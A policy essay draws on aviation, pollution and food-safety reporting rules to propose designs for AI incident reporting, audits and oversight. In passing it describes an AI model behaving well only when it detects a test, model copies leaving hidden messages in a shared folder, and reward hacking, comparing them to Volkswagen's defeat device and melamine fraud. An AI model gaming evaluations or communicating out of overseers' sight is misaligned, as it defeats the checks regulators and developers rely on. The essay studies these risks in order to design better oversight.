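Aviation has a safe harbour for events that don't fit a category. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

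The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began running it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names and other identifying details before it shares reports.

A pilot who files a report within ten days of breaking a rule can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA can still record the violation. This immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and a pilot found in violation within the past five years isn't eligible for it.

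The reporting form combines both designs. It has fields for facts such as the type of aircraft and the weather, followed by space for the reporter to describe what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Experienced aviation staff read the reports and send alerts about urgent hazards. A pilot can report a confusing chart or a badly placed switch without having to show that the event meets a legal definition. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

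Because filing is voluntary, nobody can tell how common a problem is from the number of reports. NASA doesn't investigate most reports, and reporters may be wrong about what happened or describe their own actions too favorably. Immunity is also most useful to pilots who think someone else noticed their mistake. Pilots may therefore report altitude errors that a controller could see on radar more often than private confusion in the cockpit.

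AI regulators would find parts of this system hard to copy. It protects individuals, while AI laws mostly place reporting duties on companies, and AI engineers have no licence to lose. Anonymity would also be difficult with so few frontier developers, since a detailed account of a strange training run could easily identify the company. But regulators could at least have reports go to a body that doesn't issue fines.

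### Does leniency excuse negligence?

A company that carelessly trains a dangerous model, notices the danger and files a report might escape punishment for the carelessness. Worse, a company that expects this leniency might take less care from the start.

Kaplow and Shavell reply that leniency needn't weaken deterrence. If the penalty for confessing equals the expected penalty for hiding, a careless company is no better off than before. With a 5% chance of getting caught and a $10 million fine, that penalty would be $500,000. Full immunity reduces the penalty to zero, so it should make companies somewhat more careless, but the loss of deterrence is small when they were unlikely to be caught anyway.

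Regulators can also limit what they forgive. The aviation system excludes deliberate violations and people with recent ones. The Audit Policy reduces the part of a fine based on the violation's seriousness, but not the part meant to recover what the company saved by not complying. An AI law could protect a developer from fines for an incident it reported promptly, while leaving it liable to anyone the incident hurt.

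Toffel and Short's results make the objection stronger than these replies suggest. Regulators reduced their scrutiny of companies that disclosed, yet in the earlier version of the study, facilities with bad records showed no sign of improving. A developer with a poor history might disclose a few minor problems to avoid scrutiny. Leniency on fines seems defensible, but it shouldn't come with fewer inspections, at least for companies that haven't earned them.

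### Outsiders inside the company

Regulators could rely less on companies' willingness to admit problems if other people could see the evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for letting outsiders assess the company's models. The terms of access determine how much those outsiders can disclose.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risks. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published, so readers of such a report can't tell whether anything is missing.

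Outsiders can also test the argument behind a developer's conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had maxed out most of the relevant tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR published both its original review and the updated one, with an account of the differences. A template with a field for "level of risk" could have contained the same conclusion without showing how little evidence supported it.

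A developer could let outside evaluators work alongside its staff with much the same access, which should make concealment riskier. Suppose a report would cost the developer $5 million. If the evaluators raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 30%, the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile would fall from $100 million to about $17 million. The evaluators might also notice things that employees no longer find strange.

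If a company limited evaluators to an agreed scope, they could easily miss unanticipated failures, because the people who drew up the scope would have to guess where problems would appear. Invited evaluators also have no legal right to stay, so a company that disliked their reports could decline to renew their access.

Employees see more of a developer's work than any visitor does. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear protection for whistleblowers, along with safe harbours for outsiders who evaluate models. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who found messages in a shared folder was training a coding model, so this protection might not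 apply. Like the Illinois reporting channel, it wouldn't help someone who merely found the messages puzzling.

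## Evidence from environmental regulation

US pollution regulators have used fixed forms, planning rules, measured limits and an open duty to report danger, in some cases for more than forty years. Most studies of these rules examine whether they reduced pollution, not whether they gave officials new information. A factory can reduce pollution by fixing a leak without telling the regulator, or report a leak it can't afford to fix, which leaves pollution unchanged.

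Changes in reported pollution are hard to interpret for the same reason. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* argues that better monitoring could raise or lower the releases that plants report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. If they can, a plant that used to understate its pollution may start to report it accurately, which would raise the reported total even though the air is no dirtier.

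### A form with a list of chemicals

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed an estimated 2,000 people. Partly in response, Congress passed a law in 1986 that made US manufacturers disclose how much of certain chemicals they release each year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory is close to a pure template, since officials set the list of chemicals and each plant enters the pounds it released to air, water and land or sent elsewhere.

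For the chemicals on the list, the inventory gave the public the most comprehensive data available on individual plants. Reported releases fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995. But EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), the proceedings of a workshop, describes several things that the form leaves out:

- chemicals that aren't on the list, which began with about 300 and later grew to more than 650
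- whole industries, such as mining and coal-fired power, which didn't have to report at first
- plants with fewer than ten full-time employees
- any chemical that a plant manufactures or processes in amounts up to 25,000 pounds a year, or otherwise uses in amounts up to 10,000 pounds
- how toxic each chemical is, so a plant that releases a few pounds of something very poisonous can look cleaner than one that releases a lot of something mild

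The EPA took a long time to lower its reporting thresholds, even for well-known poisons. According to a presentation by Bennear (2008), an environmental policy researcher, it lowered the threshold for mercury to 10 pounds in 2000 and for lead to 100 pounds in 2001. Before the mercury change, a plant could use thousands of pounds of mercury a year without having to report it.

The figures that do reach the inventory come from the plants themselves, and many are estimates rather than measurements. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA pollution monitors and found that large reported drops didn't always come with similar drops at the monitors. This alone doesn't prove cheating, since the monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants that don't have to report.

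De Marchi and Hamilton therefore added a test based on the digits. In many sets of naturally varying numbers, the chance that a number begins with the digit *d* is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many datasets start with 1, and under 5% start with 9. People who invent or guess figures tend not to reproduce this pattern. Where the first digits of the monitor readings became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, the first digits of the plants' own figures should have followed a similar pattern. They didn't for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, and de Marchi and Hamilton conclude that plants weren't reporting accurate estimates. The test can't identify which plants were wrong or distinguish lazy estimates from dishonest ones.

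Plants can also overstate their pollution. Public data on the EPA's website showed a hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, but a reporter ProPublica sent to investigate found that it didn't exist. A completed field let outsiders see the supposed problem, but nobody had checked whether the number was right.

### Dropping below the threshold

A plant that uses slightly less of a chemical can fall below the reporting threshold and disappear from the inventory while continuing to pollute. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) uses data from Massachusetts to estimate how much this distorts the record. On the state's own, stricter form, plants report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. Plants that have stopped reporting a chemical can also explain why in response to an optional question.

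An early version of the study, in EPA's workshop proceedings, found 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999 in which a plant reported a chemical one year and not the next. Plants answered the optional question in only 1,271 of those cases. In 844 of the answers (66%), the plant was still using the chemical but had dropped below the threshold. In about a fifth, the plant hadn't used the chemical that year, had replaced it or had eliminated it.

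*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final report on the grant that funded this work, gives an example of how much unreported releases can matter. A plant reports releasing 500 pounds each of two chemicals in 1992. In 1993 it reports 495 pounds of one and nothing for the other, which has dropped below the reporting threshold.

| Assumption about the unreported chemical | Total in 1992 | Total in 1993 | Fall |
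|---|---|---|---|
| The plant stopped releasing it | 1,000 lb | 495 lb | 50.5% |
| Releases fell by 5%, the average for all plants | 1,000 lb | 970 lb | 3% |
| Releases stayed the same | 1,000 lb | 995 lb | 0.5% |

Adding up the published figures treats plants that drop below the reporting threshold as if they release nothing. In the worst case, where those plants keep releasing their last reported amount indefinitely, as much as 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts came from plants dropping below the threshold. Researchers who sorted plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest could also put a plant in the wrong group up to 45% of the time.

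Bennear could estimate this only because plants were asked why an answer was missing. An AI regulator could similarly ask developers to explain any test or risk that appeared in last year's model report but not in this year's. It should probably make the question compulsory, since Massachusetts plants skipped the optional one in two cases out of three. AI laws also have thresholds, so a developer that kept its next model just under California's threshold for computing power could drop out of the state's records without its models becoming any safer.

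### Laws that required plants to plan

During the 1990s, 14 states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals. Plants had to review how they used these chemicals, set goals and procedures for reducing the risk, and file public reports on their progress. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those that came under such laws with those that didn't. The analysis controlled for differences between plants and companies, other regulations, residents' attitudes to the environment, and changes over time unrelated to the laws.

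Plants subject to the planning laws cut their toxic releases by 30% more than other plants, according to Stavins and Miller, and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. This is some of the best evidence that requiring firms to plan can change what they do, even when the law doesn't specify the plan's contents.

The threshold problem applies here too, though, because success was measured by releases reported to the federal inventory. The thresholds were the same in every state, so they would distort the comparison only if planning laws pushed more plants below them. That seems quite possible, since carrying out a plan to use less of a chemical moves a plant towards the threshold. Some of the 30% could therefore be pollution that continued but no longer had to be reported.

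*Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies* (Ramirez Harrington, 2013) found less encouraging results at plants owned by large US companies in the S&P 500 from 1991 to 2001. Plants in states with mandatory planning or reporting adopted more prevention practices, but these policies didn't cause meaningful reductions in pollution. Planning laws had more effect on plants already experienced in preventing pollution, and numerical targets reduced releases only at plants that had faced a lot of enforcement.

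The two studies may disagree because they looked at different firms. A large company probably had environmental staff and plans before any state required them, so the law would have changed less. Ramirez Harrington suggests that firms may have chosen practices that improved their public image or drew on technical knowledge they already had. An AI developer is more like these large companies than like a typical small factory. It already has safety staff and a published framework, so a duty to plan could produce more documents without changing how it trains its models.

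Neither study measured whether planning uncovered dangers that officials didn't know about. Plants were mostly looking for ways to use less of chemicals they already knew to be toxic, and they reported their progress to the state each year. So there is fairly good evidence that management-based rules reduce pollution, but almost no evidence on whether they uncover unknown dangers.

### An open duty to report danger

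The closest precedent for a duty to report unforeseen AI failures is section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which took effect on January 1, 1977. A company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. Congress didn't list the chemicals or the types of harm. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, the provision addressed a concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, such as those of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

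The duty to report starts well before anyone has proved that a chemical is harmful. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) tells companies to weigh how serious an effect is against how likely it is, and to give likelihood less weight as the effect gets worse. Cancer or birth defects in an animal study can be enough, even if the company believes nobody has been exposed because the chemical is still in research and development. California's provision on deceptive models sets a much higher bar. A rule modelled on section 8(e) could plausibly cover an unreleased model whose copies left each other hints in a shared folder, if the developer had reason to think this pointed to something serious.

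The notice has no compulsory form, but it must identify the chemical, summarise the harmful effects and give the source of the data. Companies originally had 15 working days to file and now have 30 calendar days. Since a 2023 rule, they have also had to put any attached health and safety study into an international template where a suitable one exists, according to a recent edition of EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. Companies therefore decide whether to report without a template and standardise the evidence afterwards, so the template is less likely to narrow what they look for.

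By mid-December 2025 the EPA had received 25,222 initial notices under section 8(e), and it expects about 552 a year from around 35 companies. Many firms have told the agency that their findings led them to warn workers and customers, change labels or manufacturing, run more tests, or stop production. The notices have provided a large amount of information that no existing form would have requested, although nobody seems to have counted how many revealed a hazard that was new to science.

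### Ten thousand late studies

By the end of the 1980s, the EPA had concluded from enforcement cases that some companies were withholding reportable studies. According to the EPA's 1991 notice, firms that found serious health effects were evaluating them further and then wrongly discounting them on the "weight of the evidence". A toxicologist might see tumours in rats, for example, set them against other studies that found none, and decide that the overall risk was low. The EPA held that companies should report first and leave that assessment to the agency. Some companies complained that the high penalties for late reporting discouraged firms from searching their old files at all, as the theory of reporting incentives would predict.

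In February 1991 the agency offered reduced penalties to companies that agreed to search their files for overdue studies. They would pay $15,000 for each late study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million per company. The ordinary maximum penalty was $25,000 for each day a study was late, or about $9 million for one year.

EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* (2017) reports that 123 companies joined the programme and made about 10,500 submissions, an average of about 85 per company. The agency received 20,070 initial notices in total between 1977 and November 2015, so the programme brought in more than ordinary reporting did over those 39 years.

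Not all 10,500 studies were important. Companies had good reason to submit doubtful cases. After 167 animal studies a company reached the $1 million limit, and every further study was free. If it left a study out and the EPA later decided the study should have been included, the company faced the full penalty. Even if only a tenth of the studies mattered, about a thousand warnings had stayed in company files for as long as 14 years.

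In most of these cases the companies had already paid for a study and seen the result. The result went unreported because somebody decided it wasn't serious enough or wasn't worth the trouble of reporting. An AI developer's staff could likewise talk themselves out of reporting a strange result by running more tests until one came out reassuring. A rule could guard against this by counting the reporting deadline from the first result and letting the developer send the reassuring test later.

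### Twenty years of silence about PFOA

In 1951, DuPont began using PFOA in connection with its Teflon products at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. PFOA is a synthetic chemical that stays in human blood for years. EPA's memo on its settlement with DuPont describes what the company knew and how the agency eventually found out.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1981 | DuPont obtained blood results from pregnant workers and their babies, the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta |
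| 1987 to 1991 | DuPont found repeatedly that tap water near the plant contained more PFOA than its own guideline for the community allowed |
| 1996 | DuPont settled past reporting violations under the EPA's audit programme, without having submitted the 1981 results |
| 1997 | The EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under a waste permit, and the reply left out the 1981 results |
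| March 2001 | Robert Bilott, a lawyer in a class action against DuPont, sent the EPA documents he had obtained through the case |
| July 2004 | The EPA filed its first complaint |
| 2005 | DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects |

The open duty failed for almost 20 years, and two other methods that should have worked better also failed. The audit programme offered DuPont a small, capped penalty for admitting this kind of lapse. The 1997 request was a direct question about a named chemical and, read plainly, covered the human data. DuPont might have given the same incomplete answer to a template with a field for PFOA's toxicity.

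DuPont denied that it had withheld anything so important, arguing that the 1981 results only confirmed similar animal data it had already given the EPA. The EPA considered the results highly significant because it had no other human data on the question. ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA* reports that the company settled "without any admission of liability". DuPont's argument shows how much room the term "substantial risk" leaves for a company to avoid reporting.

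The settlement was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, but it was small beside the legal maximum. For the 1981 results alone, the agency counted 5,709 days at $25,000 and 1,495 days at $27,500:

5,709 × $25,000 + 1,495 × $27,500 = $183.8 million

The total penalty was less than 6% of that. EPA explains that it might have won much less in court. A judge could have decided that DuPont's silence hadn't directly disrupted the agency's work, which would have lowered the maximum under EPA's penalty policy to about $6.1 million. A five-year time limit could have cut the statutory maximum to $16.6 million. Such a limit protects a company more the longer it hides something, so under an AI law the limit should probably run from when the regulator finds out.

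The audit programme weakened the case about drinking water. While running the programme, the EPA suspended its guidance on when companies had to report environmental contamination, and didn't publish a replacement until 2003. DuPont claimed that the agency had waived enforcement in the meantime. The judge admitted "great difficulty making sense" of the documents. A regulator that offers leniency for past failures needs to state exactly which duties still apply.

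The Toxics Release Inventory also failed to elicit information about PFOA. The chemical was not on the inventory's list until the 2020 National Defense Authorization Act added it, so before then DuPont could complete its form without mentioning it. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act did make DuPont's silence illegal, and this had some effect on other companies. EPA reports that section 8(e) notices and voluntary submissions both increased significantly after it filed its first complaint. However, the case began only after people living near the plant sued, and an AI model used only inside its developer has no comparable group of outsiders who could sue.

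### How far the chemical precedent goes

Section 8(e) requires companies to report what they learn but not to test anything, so a company that never tests a chemical has little to report. According to EPA, larger companies file nearly all the notices, mainly because they can afford the toxicity tests that produce most of the reportable findings. A similar duty should elicit more information from AI developers, who have to test their models anyway.

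Chemical companies can also recognise a danger more easily than AI developers can. A particular chemical's hazard may be unexpected, but cancer, birth defects and nerve damage are familiar harms, and toxicologists have standard ways to look for them. An engineer who finds messages between copies of a model has no comparable measure of harm. Chemical companies had trained toxicologists and decades of guidance and still failed to report thousands of studies, so AI developers may well miss a larger share of what they should report.

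The regulator also has to read the reports it receives. The EPA gives every notice a quick screening, but it has struggled to keep up. In October 2025, it announced that it had cleared a backlog by reviewing over 3,000 notices, more than five years' worth at the expected rate, and had sent over 900 to other parts of the agency (EPA, 2025). It had earlier left notices from 2019 to 2021 unpublished because it lacked resources. Even with only a few AI developers to oversee, a small office could receive more notices than it can properly investigate.

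### Limits that hold during the test

Under a performance standard, firms can improve the measured result without changing much else. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars. US rules limited how much nitrogen oxide a car could emit, and officials checked compliance with a standard laboratory test. In a September 2015 notice of violation, the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected tests from signs such as steering and speed. The software turned the emission controls up for the test and down for normal driving, when some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

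Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars on real roads. No extra field on the certification form would have revealed it. An AI model could also behave well only when it detects a test, and training could produce this behaviour without anyone at the company intending it. The developer would then report an excellent test score in good faith. To detect the difference between test and ordinary behaviour, regulators would need evidence from ordinary use, such as randomly chosen logs.

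Predictable checks can have a similar effect even when nobody tampers with the measurement. Under the Clean Air Act, some US air monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a schedule published in advance. Using satellite data, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The difference came from lower pollution on monitored days, particularly when a city was at risk of breaking the limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped time the improvement.

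The readings in Zou's study were accurate, but they came from unusually clean days. Satellites were useful because they collected data every day. A developer that knew when an evaluation would take place could likewise run the most careful version of its training process that week. Unannounced checks would be harder to prepare for.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested the effect of changing this arrangement in a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator.

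The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians later repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants carried on as before.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that broke the rules. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn how much they emitted. The form and the pollution limits were the same for both groups, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't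 show how much each one contributed.

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to pay for annual audits, much as Gujarat's plants paid for theirs under the old system. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to. Repeating an AI audit would be harder than repeating a measurement at a chimney, because much of the audit depends on judgement. The regulator could plant a few known failures in the records that auditors examine, then check how many they report.

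## Evidence from food safety regulation

Much of the food industry works under hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a management-based system in which each company starts by listing its own hazards. US meat and poultry plants adopted it between 1998 and 2000, and juice makers came under a similar rule in 2001. Regulators have also set limits on bacteria and published plants' test results, so they have tried several designs on the same kinds of hazard.

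### How HACCP works

GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002), a report by the auditors who work for the US Congress, lists seven parts of a HACCP plan. A company that presses apples for juice might go through them like this:

1. List the hazards. The company considers biological, chemical and physical dangers, and decides that harmful bacteria from dirty fruit are reasonably likely.
2. Find the steps where it can control each hazard. Heating kills the bacteria, so the pasteuriser is a critical control point.
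3. Set limits. The juice must stay above a certain temperature for a certain time.
4. Monitor. A sensor records the temperature of every batch.
5. Correct. If the temperature drops too low, staff hold the batch back and heat it again.
6. Verify. Someone checks that the sensor is accurate and tests the finished juice.
7. Keep records of all this.

Suppose the apples also carry a mould toxin that survives heating, and the company didn't think of it. The company then has no control point, limit, monitoring or corrective action for the toxin. The temperature log looks perfect, and an inspector who compares the factory with its plan finds nothing wrong.

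GAO describes a similar case at a real meat plant. Staff knew of the danger and were testing a product for harmful bacteria, but the plant's HACCP plan didn't list the bacteria as a likely hazard. So the plant had no control point for them, kept no HACCP records about them and took no steps to control them during production.

The meat rule makes some allowance for unexpected hazards. *E. coli O157:H7 Contamination of Beef Products* (2002), a notice from the Food Safety and Inspection Service, which inspects US meat, says the rule names ten areas where plants should look for hazards. Plants must also reassess their plans every year, whenever something relevant changes, and after an "unforeseen hazard" appears. But the duty to reassess after an unforeseen hazard begins only once somebody has noticed it, and the plan gives nobody a particular reason to notice it.

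### Effects on illness

The best evidence that such rules make food safer comes from juice regulation. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) used national records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008 to estimate that the juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. This accounts for trends that affect both groups, such as better detection of outbreaks.

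But the juice rule also contained a performance standard. Just Food, a trade news site, reported that companies had to cut the most resistant harmful bacteria to a hundred-thousandth of the level that might be present in unprocessed juice. If a bottle would otherwise have contained 1,000 of the bacteria, the expected number after treatment is 0.01, so at most about one such bottle in a hundred would still contain any. Much of the fall in illness may have happened because more companies pasteurised their juice, and the study's overall estimate doesn't separate this from the effect of hazard analysis.

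The evidence for the 1996 meat and poultry rule is weaker. A vision document from FSIS reports that foodborne illness fell by 16% over six years, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributed the fall partly to HACCP. This is a before-and-after comparison covering the whole country and every kind of food. The rule also introduced limits on Salmonella, so even if it caused some of the fall, the HACCP plans may not have been responsible.

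A plant can also prevent illness just by controlling familiar bacteria more carefully, so these figures are weak evidence of whether hazard analysis uncovers unfamiliar dangers.

### Plants that left out the obvious

According to GAO, FSIS chose 31 of the 47 meat and poultry plants for in-depth review because they had failed two Salmonella tests in a row, and most of the others because they had tested positive for another dangerous bacterium. The reviews found many incomplete hazard analyses, and 15 of the plants had not listed even the germ that prompted their review as a likely hazard. FSIS's reviewers called one of these omissions "egregious".

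These were problem plants, so the average plant was presumably better. But they had also just received a very clear indication of what to put on the list.

Ignorance probably explains some of the omissions. One plant had based its hazard analysis on its staff's personal experience and general knowledge. But companies also had reasons to keep their plans short, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation of the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point System* (2000), an audit of 15 plants. Inspectors worked from a plant's own plan, so a plant that named fewer control points got less oversight. FSIS's model plan for fully cooked products had seven control points, while most of the plants making such products had one or two.

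FSIS published its model plans mainly to help very small plants, and it warned that companies couldn't meet the rules by copying them "as is". It came to believe that others saw the models' purpose very differently, so some companies may well have copied them, though it is unclear how many. The 15 plants in the audit departed from the models by leaving things out. For example, the models included testing the finished product for microbes, but none of the plants had made this a control point.

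The auditors also found plants avoiding test results they would have to report. A plant had to notify FSIS only if a test confirmed a specific pathogen that made the product illegal to sell. Harmless strains can cause a positive result on a general test for E. coli or Listeria, so a second test is needed to show whether the dangerous one is present. Plants often stopped after the first test. As in the economic models of disclosure, a duty to report bad results made companies less keen to look for them.

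The auditors wanted FSIS to see every positive result, including ambiguous ones. CIDRAP News' *FSIS, ConAgra share blame for massive 2002 beef recall* describes a later report with a similar recommendation, which also covered tests that plants ran for their customers.

Inspectors didn't make up for weak plans. GAO found that they had recorded no HACCP violations in 2001 at 55% of the country's roughly 5,000 plants, which surprised FSIS officials. At 10 of 43 plants where in-depth reviews found serious problems, inspectors had recorded no violations in the previous 12 months.

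The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point Implementation at Very Small Plants* (2005) reported deficient plans at 9 of 15 plants, compared with 14 of 15 in the earlier audit. The auditors attributed part of the improvement to new specialist officers who could judge the science in a plan. But some hazard analyses still didn't cover every hazard. FSIS objected that 15 plants were too few to represent the industry.

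### When the facts about E. coli changed

E. coli O157:H7, a strain of a common gut bacterium, can cause life-threatening illness. Since 1994, FSIS has treated raw ground beef containing it as illegal to sell unless the plant processes the beef further to kill it. In September 1999 the agency switched to a test about four times as sensitive, and the share of ground beef samples testing positive rose from 0.149% to 0.797%. The strain had seemed rare largely because the old test often missed it. A government study of cattle at slaughter then found it in 28% of faecal samples, whereas most earlier studies of similar cattle had found it in 2% to 6%.

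FSIS presented these findings at a public meeting in February 2000. Every plant had to reassess its plan at least once a year, so by October 2002 each should have had one or two chances to take the findings into account. FSIS believed that most had not, based on inspectors' accounts and its own in-depth reviews. It ordered all raw beef plants to reassess their plans in light of the new data unless they had already done so.

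FSIS later announced that "a majority" of plants had made major changes, but gave no number. Alvares, Lim and Green (2008), in *Results of Checklist and Reassessment of Control for Escherichia coli O157:H7*, explain that the agency had not set up an easy way to record what plants did in response. Anderson, in *Sixty Percent Fail E. coli Test*, cites a Reuters report that an early check found 60% of 35 large plants had failed to meet the rules on E. coli. FSIS's administrator described the failings as matters of science and design, not direct safety problems.

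The share of ground beef samples testing positive for contamination fell from 0.84% in 2001 to 0.78% in 2002 and 0.32% in the first eight months of 2003, according to Food Engineering's *Regulatory Watch* (2003). The order may have contributed, but FSIS also increased its inspections and ended a programme that had exempted some plants from random testing.

In 2007 positive tests and recalls increased again, and FSIS told plants to reassess once more. This time it gave its inspectors a short form to complete at each plant. They returned it for 2,002 plants, with these results:

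| What the plant did | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Reassessed its HACCP plan | 96% |
| Changed its HACCP plan | 33% |
| Changed its sanitation procedures | 15% |
| Changed another supporting programme | 35% |
| Changed at least one of the three | 52% |

Templates succeeded at the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS). In 2002, FSIS issued an order but couldn't say how many plants had acted on it. Five years later, it used a few fixed questions to learn how many had acted and what they had changed. The questions worked because officials already knew which pathogen they were worried about.

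According to a longer checklist, 93% of slaughter plants treated the strain as a likely hazard, compared with 35% of plants that grind beef. Many processors considered it unlikely because they required their suppliers to deal with it. That is reasonable if the suppliers do so reliably, but 54% of slaughter plants didn't test carcasses for the strain. A company that builds on another developer's AI model might similarly assume that the developer has already looked for alignment failures.

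The E. coli case is a fairly easy test of how well HACCP handles unlisted hazards. The bacterium was already known, a test for it existed, and it had received official attention for eight years, yet many plants didn't update their plans until the government told them to. The evidence that it was common came mostly from researchers and FSIS's own sampling, with little from the plants' hazard analyses. Plants would presumably react even more slowly to a hazard that had not yet been identified.

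### Limits on Salmonella

FSIS could apply its Salmonella standards without judging a plant's plan. Inspectors took a series of samples at each plant (51 for broiler chickens, for example), and the plant failed if too many were positive. Failing a series didn't bring quick improvement. GAO calculated that plants that failed two series in a row took an average of 20 months from the first failure to pass a third series.

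The standards also faced a legal challenge. Supreme Beef, a Texas meat processor, had to keep the share of samples containing Salmonella below 7.5%. Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. U.S. Dept. of Agriculture* reports that FSIS decided to suspend inspection there, which would have stopped production, because the company hadn't explained how it would meet the limit. Supreme Beef sued on the day the inspectors were due to leave, arguing that the Salmonella was already in the meat when it arrived.

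In December 2001, a federal appeals court invalidated the US Department of Agriculture's Salmonella standard for meat, according to CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001). The court held that the meat inspection law didn't let the department regulate raw materials before a plant received them, so the department could no longer close a plant simply for exceeding the limit. Even a measurable performance standard can fail in court if the company can blame the result on someone else.

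FSIS then turned to publicity. According to Ollinger and Bovay's *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*, the agency suggested in 2003 that it might name plants that failed their Salmonella tests, tightened the standard for chicken in 2006, and started publishing the names of poor performers in 2008. An earlier version of the study with the same title (Bovay and Ollinger, 2018) found that disclosure improved test results at plants that slaughter young chickens. *Regulation, Market Signals, and the Provision of Food Safety* (Ollinger and Rhodes, 2017) likewise links disclosure to fewer positive chicken samples between 2006 and 2014. The agency changed several things in a few years, so it is hard to be sure how much of the improvement was due to publicity.

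In this case, FSIS took the samples itself, so chicken plants couldn't avoid bad results by testing less, as companies that fear bad publicity might. An AI regulator that wanted to publish comparisons between developers would do well to run the tests itself for the same reason.

The published results covered only Salmonella. In 2000 the department's auditors had complained that FSIS's testing left out other major causes of food poisoning, such as Campylobacter, which laboratories could by then detect. Publicity about one germ gives a plant little reason to look for another, unless the same cleaning removes both.

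### Melamine and the nitrogen test

In 2008, Chinese infant formula passed its protein tests while poisoning the babies who drank it. Dealers and farmers can stretch milk by adding water, but this lowers the protein content. The laboratories that checked for protein measured nitrogen instead, because protein contains nitrogen while water, fat and sugar don't. For milk, they convert one to the other with a fixed factor:

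estimated protein = 6.38 × nitrogen

Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is about 67% nitrogen by mass. A test that estimates protein by multiplying nitrogen content by 6.38 therefore counts one gram of melamine as about 4.3 grams of protein. If someone waters down milk until each litre has lost 3 grams of protein, adding 0.7 grams of melamine per litre will bring the test result back to normal.

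*Emerging risks Melamine* (2018), by the risk governance organisation IRGC, attributes at least six deaths, 51,900 hospitalisations and an estimated 294,000 illnesses to contaminated infant formula, mostly from kidney stones and related problems. Laboratories could have measured the nitrogen correctly and filled in every field of a form honestly without detecting the melamine. Comparing companies would have helped less than usual, because investigators eventually found melamine in formula from 22 manufacturers.

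Whoever devised the fraud probably understood the test. Wang Shiping, a food scientist quoted in ChinaFile's *Food in China*, thought farmers couldn't have come up with it because it required knowledge of the testing method and the chemistry of additives. Reward hacking can produce a similar result in AI systems without anyone intending fraud.

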